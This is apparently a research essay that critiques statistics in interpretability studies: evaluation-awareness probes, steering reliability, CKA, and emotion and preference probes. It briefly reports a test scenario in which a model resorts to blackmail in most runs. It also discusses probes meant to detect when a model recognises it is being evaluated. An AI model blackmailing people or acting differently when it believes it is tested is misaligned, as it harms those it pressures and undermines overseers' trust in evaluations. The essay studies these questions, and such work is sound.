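Because real prompts at each extreme vary a little, a straight-line relationship should produce a slight slope inside each extreme group, while a step between the groups leaves both flat. But the narrow range within each group makes the slight slope hard to detect. If the overall correlation is 0.80 and one group has a tenth of the overall spread, the range restriction formula gives a correlation of only 0.13 inside that group. A study would need about 450 prompts in the group to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation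 at the usual 5% significance level. Testing prompts from the middle of the range is far more informative.

### Enhanced range or a different cause

Testing only extreme conditions, known as range enhancement, inflates the correlation but does not bias the slope. If the two extreme groups also differ in something else that affects behaviour, the slope is wrong as well.

Suppose that each extra unit of projection raises the behaviour score by 0.2 points. Within any set of prompts, the projection and the scatter in behaviour around this trend both have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is 0.20. Researchers compare two equal-sized sets whose average projections are 6 units apart. In one version of the experiment, the sets don't differ in anything else that affects behaviour. In the other, the high-projection prompts also have a different format, which by itself adds 3 points to the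 behaviour score.

| | Only the projection differs | Format adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled slope | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Pooled correlation | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Formula's estimate for a single set | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| True correlation in a single set | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first version, the pooled correlation is much higher than the correlation within a set, but correcting for the range recovers the right value. In the second, the corrected value is still two and a half times too high, because the formula treats all the extra behaviour in the high group as an effect of the projection. The pooled correlation alone does not show which version produced it, but comparing the pooled slope with the slope within each set would.

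*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a real example of such a second difference. Devbunova trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests. The probe at layer 24 classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the ordinary requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, without any suggestion of a test. The probe classified 94.5% of these as evaluation too. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect. Lines from a conversational benchmark look like ordinary chat, and the probe classified none of them as evaluation.

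The probe was therefore detecting format. Multiple-choice questions tend to get short answers, so researchers who compared the probe's output with the length of the model's answers would probably have found a strong correlation, and could have mistaken it for an effect of evaluation awareness.

Devbunova also trained a probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer indicated the right answer. This probe classified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests, but all of the conversational test items, as evaluation. This suggests that the activations contain information about more than format. However, the test prompts came from the same four datasets as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets.

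### Why directions built from opposed prompts are exposed to both problems

Building a direction from two opposed sets of prompts makes both problems likely. The projection varies much more across prompts like these than it would in ordinary use, which enhances the range. The direction also picks up unwanted differences between the two sets, such as length or format, and any that affect behaviour add to the correlation.

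Testing on new prompts helps only if they lack these features. Held-out prompts from the same two sets have the same wide gap and incidental differences. Noël measured such differences in a set of 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness had used for testing. A classifier that used only word counts distinguished the test questions from the real requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" were typical of the test questions, while "write" and "message" were typical of the real requests. The harmful and harmless requests from a well-known study of refusal were just as easy to tell apart, and their length alone gave an AUROC of 0.799.

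Noël built directions with no information about evaluation by taking the paired prompts behind one published set of directions and randomly swapping the two labels within each pair. These directions' separation scores averaged between 70% and 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt formats. The comparison measured separation, not behaviour, but a direction that separates the two sets of prompts by accident would also correlate with any behaviour that differs between them.

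Selecting prompts can also change which of two directions looks better. Dunbar and Linn calculated this effect for two tests that correlate with job performance at 0.50 and 0.45. If an employer hires only people who score in the top half on the better test, its correlation among those hired falls to 0.33 and the other test's falls to 0.35. The better test looks worse because selection narrowed its range of scores more than the other test's.

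With opposed prompts, the bias favours the direction the prompts were designed to vary. Suppose that, over ordinary prompts, behaviour correlates at 0.45 with direction A and 0.50 with direction B, and the projections onto A and B correlate at 0.30. If researchers choose prompts that triple the spread along A, and the formula's assumptions hold, the correlation with behaviour rises to 0.83 for A but only 0.74 for B. The researchers would conclude that A predicts behaviour better, although B is the better predictor on ordinary prompts.

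## How can one or two points carry a correlation?

A single case can produce a strong correlation if it lies far enough from the others. Suppose nine cases form a three-by-three grid, with projections of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 and the same three values for the behaviour score. Both variables have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0. Adding a tenth case with a value of 5 on both variables raises the correlation to 0.71. If the tenth case has a value of 10 on both instead, the correlation is 0.91.

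With the tenth case at 5, both averages are 0.5, the products of the deviations sum to 22.5, and the squared deviations sum to 31.5 in each column. The tenth case contributes 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 of the 22.5.

### Leverage, Cook's distance and DFBETAS

Statisticians use several measures of how much one case affects a fitted line. *Leverage* measures how far the case lies from the others on the horizontal axis, here the projection:

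$$h_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}$$

Leverage ranges from $1/n$ to 1 and averages $2/n$, which is 0.2 for ten cases. The tenth case has a leverage of 0.1 + 20.25/31.5, or about 0.74, and moving it out to 10 raises this to 0.92. Leverage doesn't depend on the behaviour score, so it shows only which cases could change the line a lot. A distant case that lies near the line fitted to the other cases has high leverage but barely changes the slope.

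Residuals, the vertical distances from the fitted line, are a poor way to find the influential case here. The line fitted to all ten cases predicts a behaviour score of 3.71 for the tenth, so its residual is only 1.29. Three of the nine grid cases have larger residuals. The line passes close to the tenth case because that case largely determined it.

*Cook's distance* combines the residual $e_i$ with the leverage:

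$$D_i=\frac{e_i^2}{2s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the sum of the squared residuals divided by $n-2$. The result measures how far the line's predictions for all the cases move if we remove case $i$. It is 4.8 for the tenth case and at most 0.3 for any other. Analysts commonly look more closely at anything above 1.

*DFBETAS* measures the change in a single coefficient, such as the slope $b$, in units of its standard error:

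$$\text{DFBETAS}_i=\frac{b-b_{(i)}}{s_{(i)}\big/\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}}$$

The subscript $(i)$ marks a quantity calculated without case $i$. Removing the tenth case lowers the slope from 0.71 to 0, which gives a DFBETAS of 3.5, above a common cut-off of $2/\sqrt n$ (0.63 here). DFBETAS is the most direct of the three measures for a claim that behaviour rises with the projection, because Cook's distance also counts changes in the height of the line.

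A plot often shows the problem faster than any of these numbers. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets of eleven points with almost the same averages, variances, fitted line and correlation (0.82). The first is a noisy linear trend and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a line and one lies well above it. In the fourth, ten points share the same horizontal value, so the slope is determined by the eleventh, which has a leverage of 1.

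### Several outliers can hide one another

In the twelve invented cases from the first section, the four cases in condition C together act as the distant point. Removing all four lowers the correlation from 0.95 to 0.20. However, the diagnostics don't flag any of them individually. Their highest leverage is 0.29, below the common cut-off of twice the average, and the largest Cook's distance in the dataset is 0.35. Removing any single case leaves the correlation between 0.94 and 0.96.

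When we remove one case from C, the other three keep the line in place, so each case seems to have little effect by itself. This is called *masking*. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of finding small sets of observations whose removal reverses the sign of a slope. Some methods estimate the effect of removing each observation alone and then add up the largest effects. For the twelve cases, adding up the five largest effects predicts that removing those five would lower the slope from 0.95 to 0.83.

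A greedy method instead removes the most influential case, refits the line, and repeats. On the twelve cases, successive removals change the slope from 0.95 to 0.89, 0.84, 0.75, 0.20 and then −0.08. The first four cases removed are those in C, and the largest drop, from 0.75 to 0.20, comes only when the last of them is removed. Of the methods Huang and colleagues compared, only a greedy one passed all their tests on synthetic and real data.

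Interpretability researchers usually know which condition each case belongs to, so they can leave out one whole condition at a time and recompute the correlation. In the example, the correlation is 0.95 without A, 0.96 without B and 0.20 without C.

Leaving out an extreme condition also restricts the range, which can lower the correlation even when there is no problem. Range restriction alone should leave the slope about the same, but here the slope falls from 0.95 to 0.20.

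### What Spearman's correlation can and cannot fix

Researchers often report Spearman's correlation as a check against outliers, and it works well against a single one. For the nine grid cases plus the distant one, Spearman's correlation is 0.29 and Pearson's is 0.71. Moving the tenth case from 5 to 10, or to 1,000, doesn't change Spearman's correlation, because that case already has the highest rank on both variables.

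Suppose the cases form two clusters, one entirely above the other on both variables, with no relation between the variables inside either cluster. If the upper cluster contains a fraction $p$ of a large sample, Spearman's correlation is about $3p(1-p)$. This is 0.03 when 1% of the cases are in the upper cluster, 0.27 at 10% and 0.75 at 50%. The distance between the clusters makes no difference once they stop overlapping, because Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks.

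So a high Spearman correlation in a large sample is good evidence that the result does not come from just one or two cases. It can still come from a whole condition, as it largely does from C in the twelve cases.

### The smallest set that reverses a conclusion

A more general check is to find the smallest number of observations whose removal would change a study's conclusion. Trying every subset is impractical even for small datasets. There are more than a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, so testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) provides a fast way to estimate this minimum number.

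Their method gives each observation a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would mean removing it. It then calculates how quickly the result changes as each weight begins to fall. For the slope of a fitted line, this influence score is

$$\psi_i=\frac{(x_i-\bar x)\,e_i}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}$$

An observation has a large score only if it is far from both the average projection and the line. The method sorts the scores, selects the observations whose removal should change the result most in the chosen direction, and adds their scores to estimate the total change. It then reruns the analysis without those observations. If the conclusion changes, it definitely depends on them, although removing a smaller set might also change it.

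The rerun matters most for high-leverage cases. In the ten-case example, the tenth case has a score of 0.18, so the method predicts that removing it will lower the slope from 0.71 to 0.53, but the slope falls to 0. The exact change is the score divided by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the case's leverage, so the score underestimates the change more as leverage rises.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to well-known economics studies. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, removing a single household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Other results survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data. They also found that this sensitivity can arise whenever the effect is small relative to the noise, even without gross outliers or a wrong model. Standard errors don't capture it, because they shrink as the sample grows while the noise in individual observations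 does not. They advise against discarding a sensitive result and suggest interpreting it as less likely to hold in a slightly different population.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A statistical model then scores each language model so that the difference between two scores determines the probability that one beats the other. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in one dataset changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the model that moved up had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th.

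MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgements, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were easier to reverse when scores were closer. A change of leader may not mean much when the top two scores are almost equal, but reversing the sign of a strong correlation by removing 0.003% of the data would be far more serious.

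### Self-descriptive words and activation statistics

These checks help in assessing *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026), which studies whether the words a model uses about itself correspond to what happens in its activations. The prompt asks the model to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing in one response, inventing words as needed. Dadfar counts words from families such as "loop" (which includes "recursive" and "circular") and "shimmer" (which includes "flicker"). He also calculates statistics on the lengths of the activation vectors at successive tokens, such as their standard deviation and their autocorrelation, which measures how closely each length is related to the one before. Each run provides one count for each word family and one value of each statistic.

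For Llama 3.1 70B, there were 50 ordinary runs and 70 pairs of runs, each pair consisting of one with steering and one without. Another 50 runs used Qwen 2.5 32B. Dadfar recalculated the main correlations after removing outliers and with Spearman's method:

| Model | Word family and activation statistic | Pearson | Outliers removed | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | loop, autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
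| Llama | surge, maximum length | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Llama | shimmer, standard deviation of length (changes within pairs) | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Qwen | mirror, low-frequency power | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Qwen | expand, low-frequency power | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Qwen | resonance, maximum length | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

All of these correlations remain significant without the outliers, so a few extreme runs don't fully explain any of them. But those runs account for a good part of some correlations. For "resonance", removing them lowers the variance explained from 29% to 9%.

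The "shimmer" result gets stronger, but its plot raises a different concern. Most of the 70 pairs lie at or near zero on the word count because the model rarely uses these words, so a correlation can come mainly from the difference between runs that use the word and runs that don't. Suppose that 20 pairs showed an increase and 50 showed no change, and we scored them as 1 and 0. A difference of 0.85 standard deviations in activation variability between the two groups would be enough for a correlation of 0.36. Neither outlier removal nor ranking tests for this. Computing the correlation among only the runs in which the count changed would test for it, but that check is missing.

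For two other word families, "pulse" and "void", Dadfar did find that a few extreme steered runs drove the pooled correlations. He treats those results as preliminary.

Response length could also explain the correlation, because Dadfar uses raw word counts and longer responses tend to contain more of every word. He argues that length results from deeper self-examination and should not be adjusted for. But the ordinary word "pull", which comes from the prompt, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop" did. Also in Qwen, the correlation between "resonance" and mid-frequency power fell from 0.45 to −0.04 after he divided the power by the number of tokens.

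As a control, the model wrote about things like roller coasters and knitting, using "loop" words nine times as often. The correlation with autocorrelation was only 0.05, which Dadfar takes as evidence that the relation is specific to self-examination. But with 25 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.44, and the difference between the two correlations is not significant at the 5% level.

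In the matching control for "surge", the correlation was 0.60, but the 25 texts covered five topics. Texts about electrical surges had higher peaks in activation length than texts about crowds, so differences between topics could account for much of the correlation. Calculating the correlation within each topic would help to test this explanation.

Dadfar proposes a stronger test for future work, which would check whether the parts of a single response that contain "loop" words also have higher autocorrelation than the rest. This would rule out explanations based on anything that differs only between whole runs, including their total length.

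### Predicting which datasets are easy to steer

In other studies, each point is a whole dataset. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) built directions for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, each from its own dataset of multiple-choice questions. Adding the direction shifted the model towards the desired answer on average, but shifted it away from that answer on about a third of questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

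Two geometric measures predicted which datasets were easier to steer: how closely the activation differences for individual question pairs aligned with their average, and how well the two kinds of answer separated along the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account of the work, reports significant Spearman correlations between each measure and steering success.

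Ranking protects these results against one unusual dataset, but it doesn't show whether the relation is gradual across all 36 points or mostly a contrast between a group of easy behaviours and a group of hard ones. With that many points, any correlation above about 0.33 is significant, so significance does little to distinguish these two cases. Recalculating without the easiest group would help tell them apart.

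A relation across datasets also may not hold across individual questions. Braun compared seven prompt formats for building the directions. Datasets that were easy to steer with one format tended to be easy with the others, and many of the correlations between formats exceeded 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. The geometric measures could therefore help in choosing which behaviours to steer without predicting which questions will respond.

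*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) separates these levels further. It uses 38 datasets and six models, and each point is one dataset at one layer. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, divided by the total variance within each kind. Its Pearson correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model.

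They then subtracted each dataset's average from both variables, so that only differences between layers within the same dataset remained. Across all models the Pearson correlation was still 0.74, which is strong evidence that differences between datasets don't explain the whole result. Subtracting each layer's average instead also gave 0.74. But they applied these controls one at a time. Steering may work best in certain layers for reasons unrelated to the ratio, and subtracting dataset averages alone doesn't remove that pattern.

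After the dataset control, Spearman's correlation was only 0.56. The gap between Pearson's and Spearman's correlations was even larger for Qwen3 14B, at 0.73 and 0.43. If one variable always rose with the other along a curve, Spearman's correlation would be the higher of the two. The gap therefore suggests that some points with extreme values contribute a lot to Pearson's correlation. Calculating each point's leverage, or recalculating the correlation with whole datasets removed, would show how much.

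Bhattarai and Alhanai's confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Neighbouring layers of a model often have similar activations, so the points from one dataset are far from independent. They used 5,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data) but don't state whether they redrew whole datasets or single points.

The paper includes one useful comparison of pooled and within-group correlations. In artificial data with a known true direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a pooled correlation of 0.91 with how well the method recovered that direction. When the correlation was calculated separately within each of 300 configurations, the median was 0.92. The intrinsic dimension of the activation differences (roughly, how many dimensions they vary in) had a pooled correlation of −0.42 with recovery, but the median within configurations was 0.006, so the pooled correlation came from differences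 between configurations.

### Outliers and the similarity index CKA

The same problem has a longer history in research that compares whole representations. A widely used measure, centred kernel alignment or *CKA*, compares the activations that two networks, or two layers, produce for the same inputs. Its simplest version, linear CKA, is 1 when the two sets of activations match except for rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If each representation has one dimension, linear CKA equals the square of Pearson's correlation, so distant points affect it in the same way. For the ten cases at the start of this section, linear CKA would be 0.51 with the last case at 5 and 0.83 with it at 10.

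One point can also make similar representations look different. Suppose two one-dimensional representations are identical, each with nine points that have a variance of 1 and a tenth point at their average, so their CKA is 1. Moving the tenth point 10 units from the average in only one representation lowers CKA to 0.09, although the other nine points still match exactly.

Davari and colleagues reported in 2023 that moving a small subset of points could change CKA substantially in neural networks, even when the change made little difference to how well a classifier could use the representation. Researchers have since proposed alternatives. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) introduced a separate similarity score for each input, so researchers can see which inputs two models represent differently. *Scalable and Interpretable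 Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses measures based on order instead of size. Outliers can affect these measures only up to a limit, which depends on how many outliers there are but not on how far away they lie. The paper tested the measures by disturbing 2% of the points in two sets of representations, one artificial and one from an image model.

CKA can still be stable on ordinary data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) recalculated linear CKA on 500 random subsets of 10,000 images and found stable values for all pairs of models. A version of CKA that gives more weight to nearby points varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images. But random subsets usually contain about the same proportion of unusual images as the full set, so comparing them tests for sampling noise and can miss a dependence on a few particular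 points.

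## Do emotion and preference probes track how much a model likes a task, or only the kind of task?

A language model will almost always choose writing poetry over helping with a fraud, so any projection that differs between creative work and crime will correlate with the model's choices, even if the projection cannot predict whether the model prefers poetry to proofreading. Two research groups reported high correlations between a projection and a model's preferences in 2026. One group published the score of every activity it tested, so readers can calculate how much of the correlation comes from differences between kinds of activity.

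### Sixty-four activities in eight categories

For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic computed a direction in the activations of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, in which a character feels the emotion but the text never names it. Each direction is the average activation over that emotion's stories minus the average over all the emotions. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues, because features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the projections.

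They then wrote 64 activities, eight in each of eight categories: Helpful, Engaging, Social, Self-curiosity, Neutral, Aversive, Misaligned and Unsafe. The model chose between the two activities in every possible pair, in both orders. The researchers used these choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity. In this rating system, which comes from chess, a player's score rises with each win, and rises more for beating a stronger opponent. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

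Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the projections on the words describing the activity. Across the 64 activities, Elo scores correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" projection and at −0.74 with the "hostile" one. They concluded that the probes pick up signals correlated with the model's preferences. That conclusion is true whether or not the correlation also holds within categories of activity.

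The study reports no correlation within any category. However, its appendix lists the category, Elo score and both projections for every activity. These rounded values give pooled correlations of 0.72 and −0.74, and the following figures for each category (projections multiplied by 1,000):

| Category | Mean Elo | Mean "blissful" | Mean "hostile" | Elo and "blissful" within category | Elo and "hostile" within category |
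|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2,002 | 16.9 | −12.8 | −0.11 | −0.23 |
| Engaging | 1,980 | 14.8 | −12.9 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Self-curiosity | 1,920 | 14.6 | −11.6 | 0.51 | −0.57 |
| Social | 1,795 | 7.1 | −0.4 | 0.94 | −0.91 |
| Neutral | 1,583 | 7.4 | −10.3 | −0.44 | 0.40 |
| Aversive | 1,177 | 5.1 | −2.4 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| Misaligned | 944 | −3.9 | 5.1 | 0.27 | −0.54 |
| Unsafe | 599 | −11.3 | 17.9 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

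Differences between task categories account for 65% of the variance in Elo, 55% in "blissful" and 64% in "hostile" (η²). Across category averages, Elo's correlation is 0.96 with "blissful" and −0.91 with "hostile". After subtracting each category's averages, these correlations weaken to 0.35 and −0.44. Differences between categories account for about 80% of each pooled correlation.

The correlations of 0.35 and −0.44 are both statistically significant, so the probes contain some information beyond the category. But much of it comes from one category, Social. With eight activities, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only Social passes that threshold. Without Social, the within-category correlations weaken to 0.10 and −0.25, and neither is significantly different from zero. Both estimates are imprecise, however, and the 95% confidence interval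 for the first runs from about −0.18 to 0.37, so a moderate relation is still possible.

### Why the Social category is different

Four of the eight activities in the Social category are pleasant: working with a human as partners, being trusted, being thanked, and having someone confide in the model. The other four are unpleasant: being criticised, doubted, compared unfavourably with another AI system, and treated purely as a tool. Every pleasant activity has a higher Elo score and a higher "blissful" projection than every unpleasant one.

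The high correlation within Social is some evidence in the probes' favour. All eight activities concern how people treat the model, and the projection still separates the ones the model prefers from the ones it doesn't. It therefore tracks something other than the category label, probably whether the description is of something good or bad. But this effectively splits Social into pleasant and unpleasant activities, and the high correlation comes mostly from the difference between those two groups. Among the four pleasant activities, the correlation between preference and the "blissful" projection is only 0.13. Among the four unpleasant ones, preference and projection give exactly the same ranking, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

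Some activities with similar "blissful" projections have very different Elo scores. The highest-rated activity, openly admitting uncertainty or error, has a projection of 0.004. Having a carefully crafted response completely ignored has the same projection, but its Elo score is almost 1,800 points lower. Working on something boring has a slightly higher projection than being thanked (0.023 against 0.022), but its Elo score is 1,175 points lower.

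The slope is also steeper between categories than within them. A rise of 0.01 in the "blissful" projection corresponds to a rise of 525 Elo points between categories, but only 157 within them, or 40 if Social is left out. Random error in the projections could flatten the slope within categories, and it would have less effect between them because averaging eight activities removes most of it. Some error is likely, since each projection comes from a single short phrase. But error would have to make up roughly 70% of the variance in the projection within categories to explain the whole difference between 525 and 157. Measuring each activity in several different wordings would show whether it does.

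The harmful activities strengthen the correlation, but it persists without them. Leaving out the Unsafe category lowers it from 0.72 to 0.60 for "blissful" and from −0.74 to −0.62 for "hostile". Leaving out Misaligned as well gives 0.49 and −0.51 across the remaining 48 activities. The "blissful" slope also falls, from 360 points per 0.01 to 243, so range restriction is not the only reason the correlation weakens. The relation among the remaining activities is still largely a difference between kinds of activity.

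Another of the study's experiments shows that emotion projections can change gradually when the kind of prompt stays the same. A user says that they have taken a certain number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number. The projections tracked how dangerous the dose was, but the researchers did not measure whether the model's behaviour changed along with them.

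### What the steering experiment adds

The strongest evidence that these directions matter for preferences comes from steering. Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion direction to the words describing 32 of the activities, left the other 32 alone, and repeated all the choices. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. These effects are substantial, given a standard deviation of 618 across all the activities. Category differences cannot explain them, because they compared each activity's score with its own score before steering.

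Steering also reveals differences between layers that the correlation doesn't. Projections correlated with preferences about equally well in all the layers that Sofroniew and colleagues tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones.

The steering push was half as long as an average activation, which is much larger than the natural differences between activities. If the published projections are cosines, as in the study's other plots, the "blissful" values of all 64 activities lie within a range of 0.057, while steering would change the cosine by about 0.45. Even a somewhat weaker push towards "blissful" changed how the model described activities, and it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". The experiment therefore doesn't show that a natural difference of 0.01 between two helpful tasks affects which one the model chooses.

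The researchers steered with 35 emotions. Adding emotions whose projections correlated positively with Elo tended to raise it, and adding those with negative correlations tended to lower it. Across the 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's original correlation with Elo and its steering effect on Elo was 0.85.

This correlation could itself come from two groups. The researchers chose emotions to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference. Suppose half were pleasant and half unpleasant, and that within each half an emotion's original correlation with preference was unrelated to its steering effect. The overall correlation would still be 0.85 if the two halves' averages differed by 4.8 within-group standard deviations on both measures. Steering with a pleasant emotion would then raise preference and steering with an unpleasant one would lower it, but the original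 correlations wouldn't help predict which of two pleasant emotions had the larger effect.

Some evidence supports this explanation. When a language model rated how positive each of the 171 emotions is, its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotions' correlations with preference. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that this positive–negative dimension, called *valence*, accounts for much of the link between emotion directions and preferences. In *Gemotions*, a reproduction of other parts of the study on Google's Gemma 4 31B, valence was also the main way the 171 directions differed, accounting for 32% to 39% of the variance among them at each of 11 layers. But the emotions could be spread continuously along this dimension instead of forming two clusters. Calculating the correlation separately for the pleasant and unpleasant emotions among the 35 would distinguish these possibilities, but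 Sofroniew and colleagues don't report it.

*Gemotions* repeated another of the original study's steering tests, in which the model can resort to blackmail. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. These changes are all in the expected direction, but with 100 runs per condition, even the largest difference, between 82% and 91%, is not quite significant at the 5% level.

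### The reproduction on Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the preference experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model, using the same 171 emotions and 64 activities. The "content" projection correlated with Elo at 0.70 and the "hostile" projection at −0.71, almost the same as in Claude.

The agreement shows that the pooled result is not specific to Claude. It is weaker evidence that the emotion directions track how much a model likes each activity, because reusing the activities also reproduces the differences between categories. Llama's average Elo scores were 1,310 for Self-curiosity, 1,292 for Helpful, 1,211 for Social, 1,151 for Engaging, 983 for Neutral, 726 for Unsafe, 707 for Aversive and 621 for Misaligned. These eight averages correlate at 0.92 with Claude's. If both models prefer the same kinds of activity, and the emotion directions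 in both distinguish those kinds, the pooled correlations will be similar even if the directions don't predict preferences within a category in either model.

The category averages have a standard deviation of 263 points. Calculating the between-condition share of the variance (η²) also requires the standard deviation of the individual scores, which Hong does not report. If it were 300 across all 64 activities, η² would be 263²/300², or 0.77. If it were 350, η² would be 0.56. Calculating the within-category correlation with the formula for splitting a correlation also requires the pooled correlation, the spread of the projections and their average in each category. A table of the 64 scores and projections, like the one in the original study, would be enough to calculate both.

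Hong also reports that 139 of the 171 emotions had a correlation with Elo above 0.3 in absolute value. These correlations are not independent, because they all use the same 64 Elo scores and many of the emotion directions are close to one another or nearly opposite. If activities differ mainly in how pleasant they are, most emotions with a clear valence will correlate with preference.

The experiment that varied only a number in each prompt reproduced fairly well. Hong used six templates and four emotions. In 19 of the 24 combinations, the projection changed in the expected direction as the number increased, and in 20 the absolute Spearman correlation was above 0.7.

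However, steering had the opposite effect from the one in Claude. Across 35 emotions, an emotion's steering effect had a correlation of −0.96 with its original correlation with Elo, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Steering with only 3 of the 35 emotions changed the average score in the expected direction. Adding "content" lowered the steered activities' scores by 4.6 points on average, while adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7.

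Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. He says that adding a pleasant emotion raises the scores of Helpful and Engaging activities but lowers the scores of Aversive, Misaligned and Unsafe ones by much more. Those three categories make up 12 of the 32 steered activities, so the overall average falls. As evidence, he cites an earlier, smaller experiment on the same model with only four categories. All ten emotions tested in it had the expected effect, and the correlation was 0.87. Adding "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points in that experiment and lowered it by 4.5 in the full one, although the directions in the two versions were very similar.

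If Hong is right, the sign of an average steering effect depends on which activities a study includes, much as a pooled correlation does. The average change in each category would test this directly, but Hong reports only the overall averages. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of stories used to build the directions.

The correlation of −0.96 is also less impressive than it looks. Hong steered with the 35 emotions that correlated most strongly with Elo, which leaves out the middle of the range and so tends to strengthen the correlation. The effects were tiny, all between about −5 and +1 Elo points, or at most 2% of the standard deviation between categories.

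Hong suggests that Llama's steering effects are so small partly because it expresses weaker preferences, with a range of Elo scores 3.6 times narrower than Claude's. That comparison uses category averages for Llama but individual activities for Claude. When category averages are used for both, Llama's range is about half as wide as Claude's (689 points versus 1,404). A twofold difference in range could account for only a small part of a roughly fiftyfold difference in steering effects.

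### A probe trained on the model's own choices

An emotion direction comes from stories and might relate to preferences only indirectly. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) instead trained a probe to predict preferences. They gave Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, and it chose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five sources, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate a *utility* for each task, a number similar to an Elo score.

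They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the entries of the model's activation, to predict the utility. The weights form a direction, found by regression rather than by subtracting two averages. The probe reads the activation at the end of a prompt that contains only one task, so its prediction can't depend on an alternative task. On held-out tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

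The probe might have learned only which topics the model likes. To check, Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics, such as maths, coding and fiction. They trained the probe on 13 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The correlation fell only to 0.834 in Gemma and 0.872 in Qwen, so the probe must have learned something that applies to topics it was not trained on.

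However, the researchers pooled the predictions for all 14 left-out topics and calculated a single correlation, rather than one within each topic. A probe could therefore score well by predicting that the model likes fiction and dislikes harmful requests, even if it couldn't predict which pieces of fiction the model prefers. Leaving out a topic prevents the probe from fitting that topic's average utility directly, but the probe may still predict that average from similar topics. For example, a probe trained on requests about security and legal matters might correctly predict a low average for harmful requests.

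A probe that predicted each topic's average perfectly, and nothing else, would have a pooled correlation equal to η, the square root of the between-condition share for utility. For such a probe to reach 0.834, topics would have to account for 0.834², or 70%, of the variance in utility. The study reports each topic's average but not this share. 70% is plausible, since the eight categories in the Claude study account for 65% of the variance in Elo. But the probe is unlikely to predict the average of an unfamiliar topic perfectly, so it probably also predicts some of the differences within topics.

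Another experiment in the study supports this. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. This time they calculated the correlation within each left-out topic and averaged the results. The average collapsed after the first removal, so it must have started well above zero, but they show it only on a graph. The pooled correlation on new tasks from familiar topics barely changed. They conclude that the directions found after the first contain topic-specific information.

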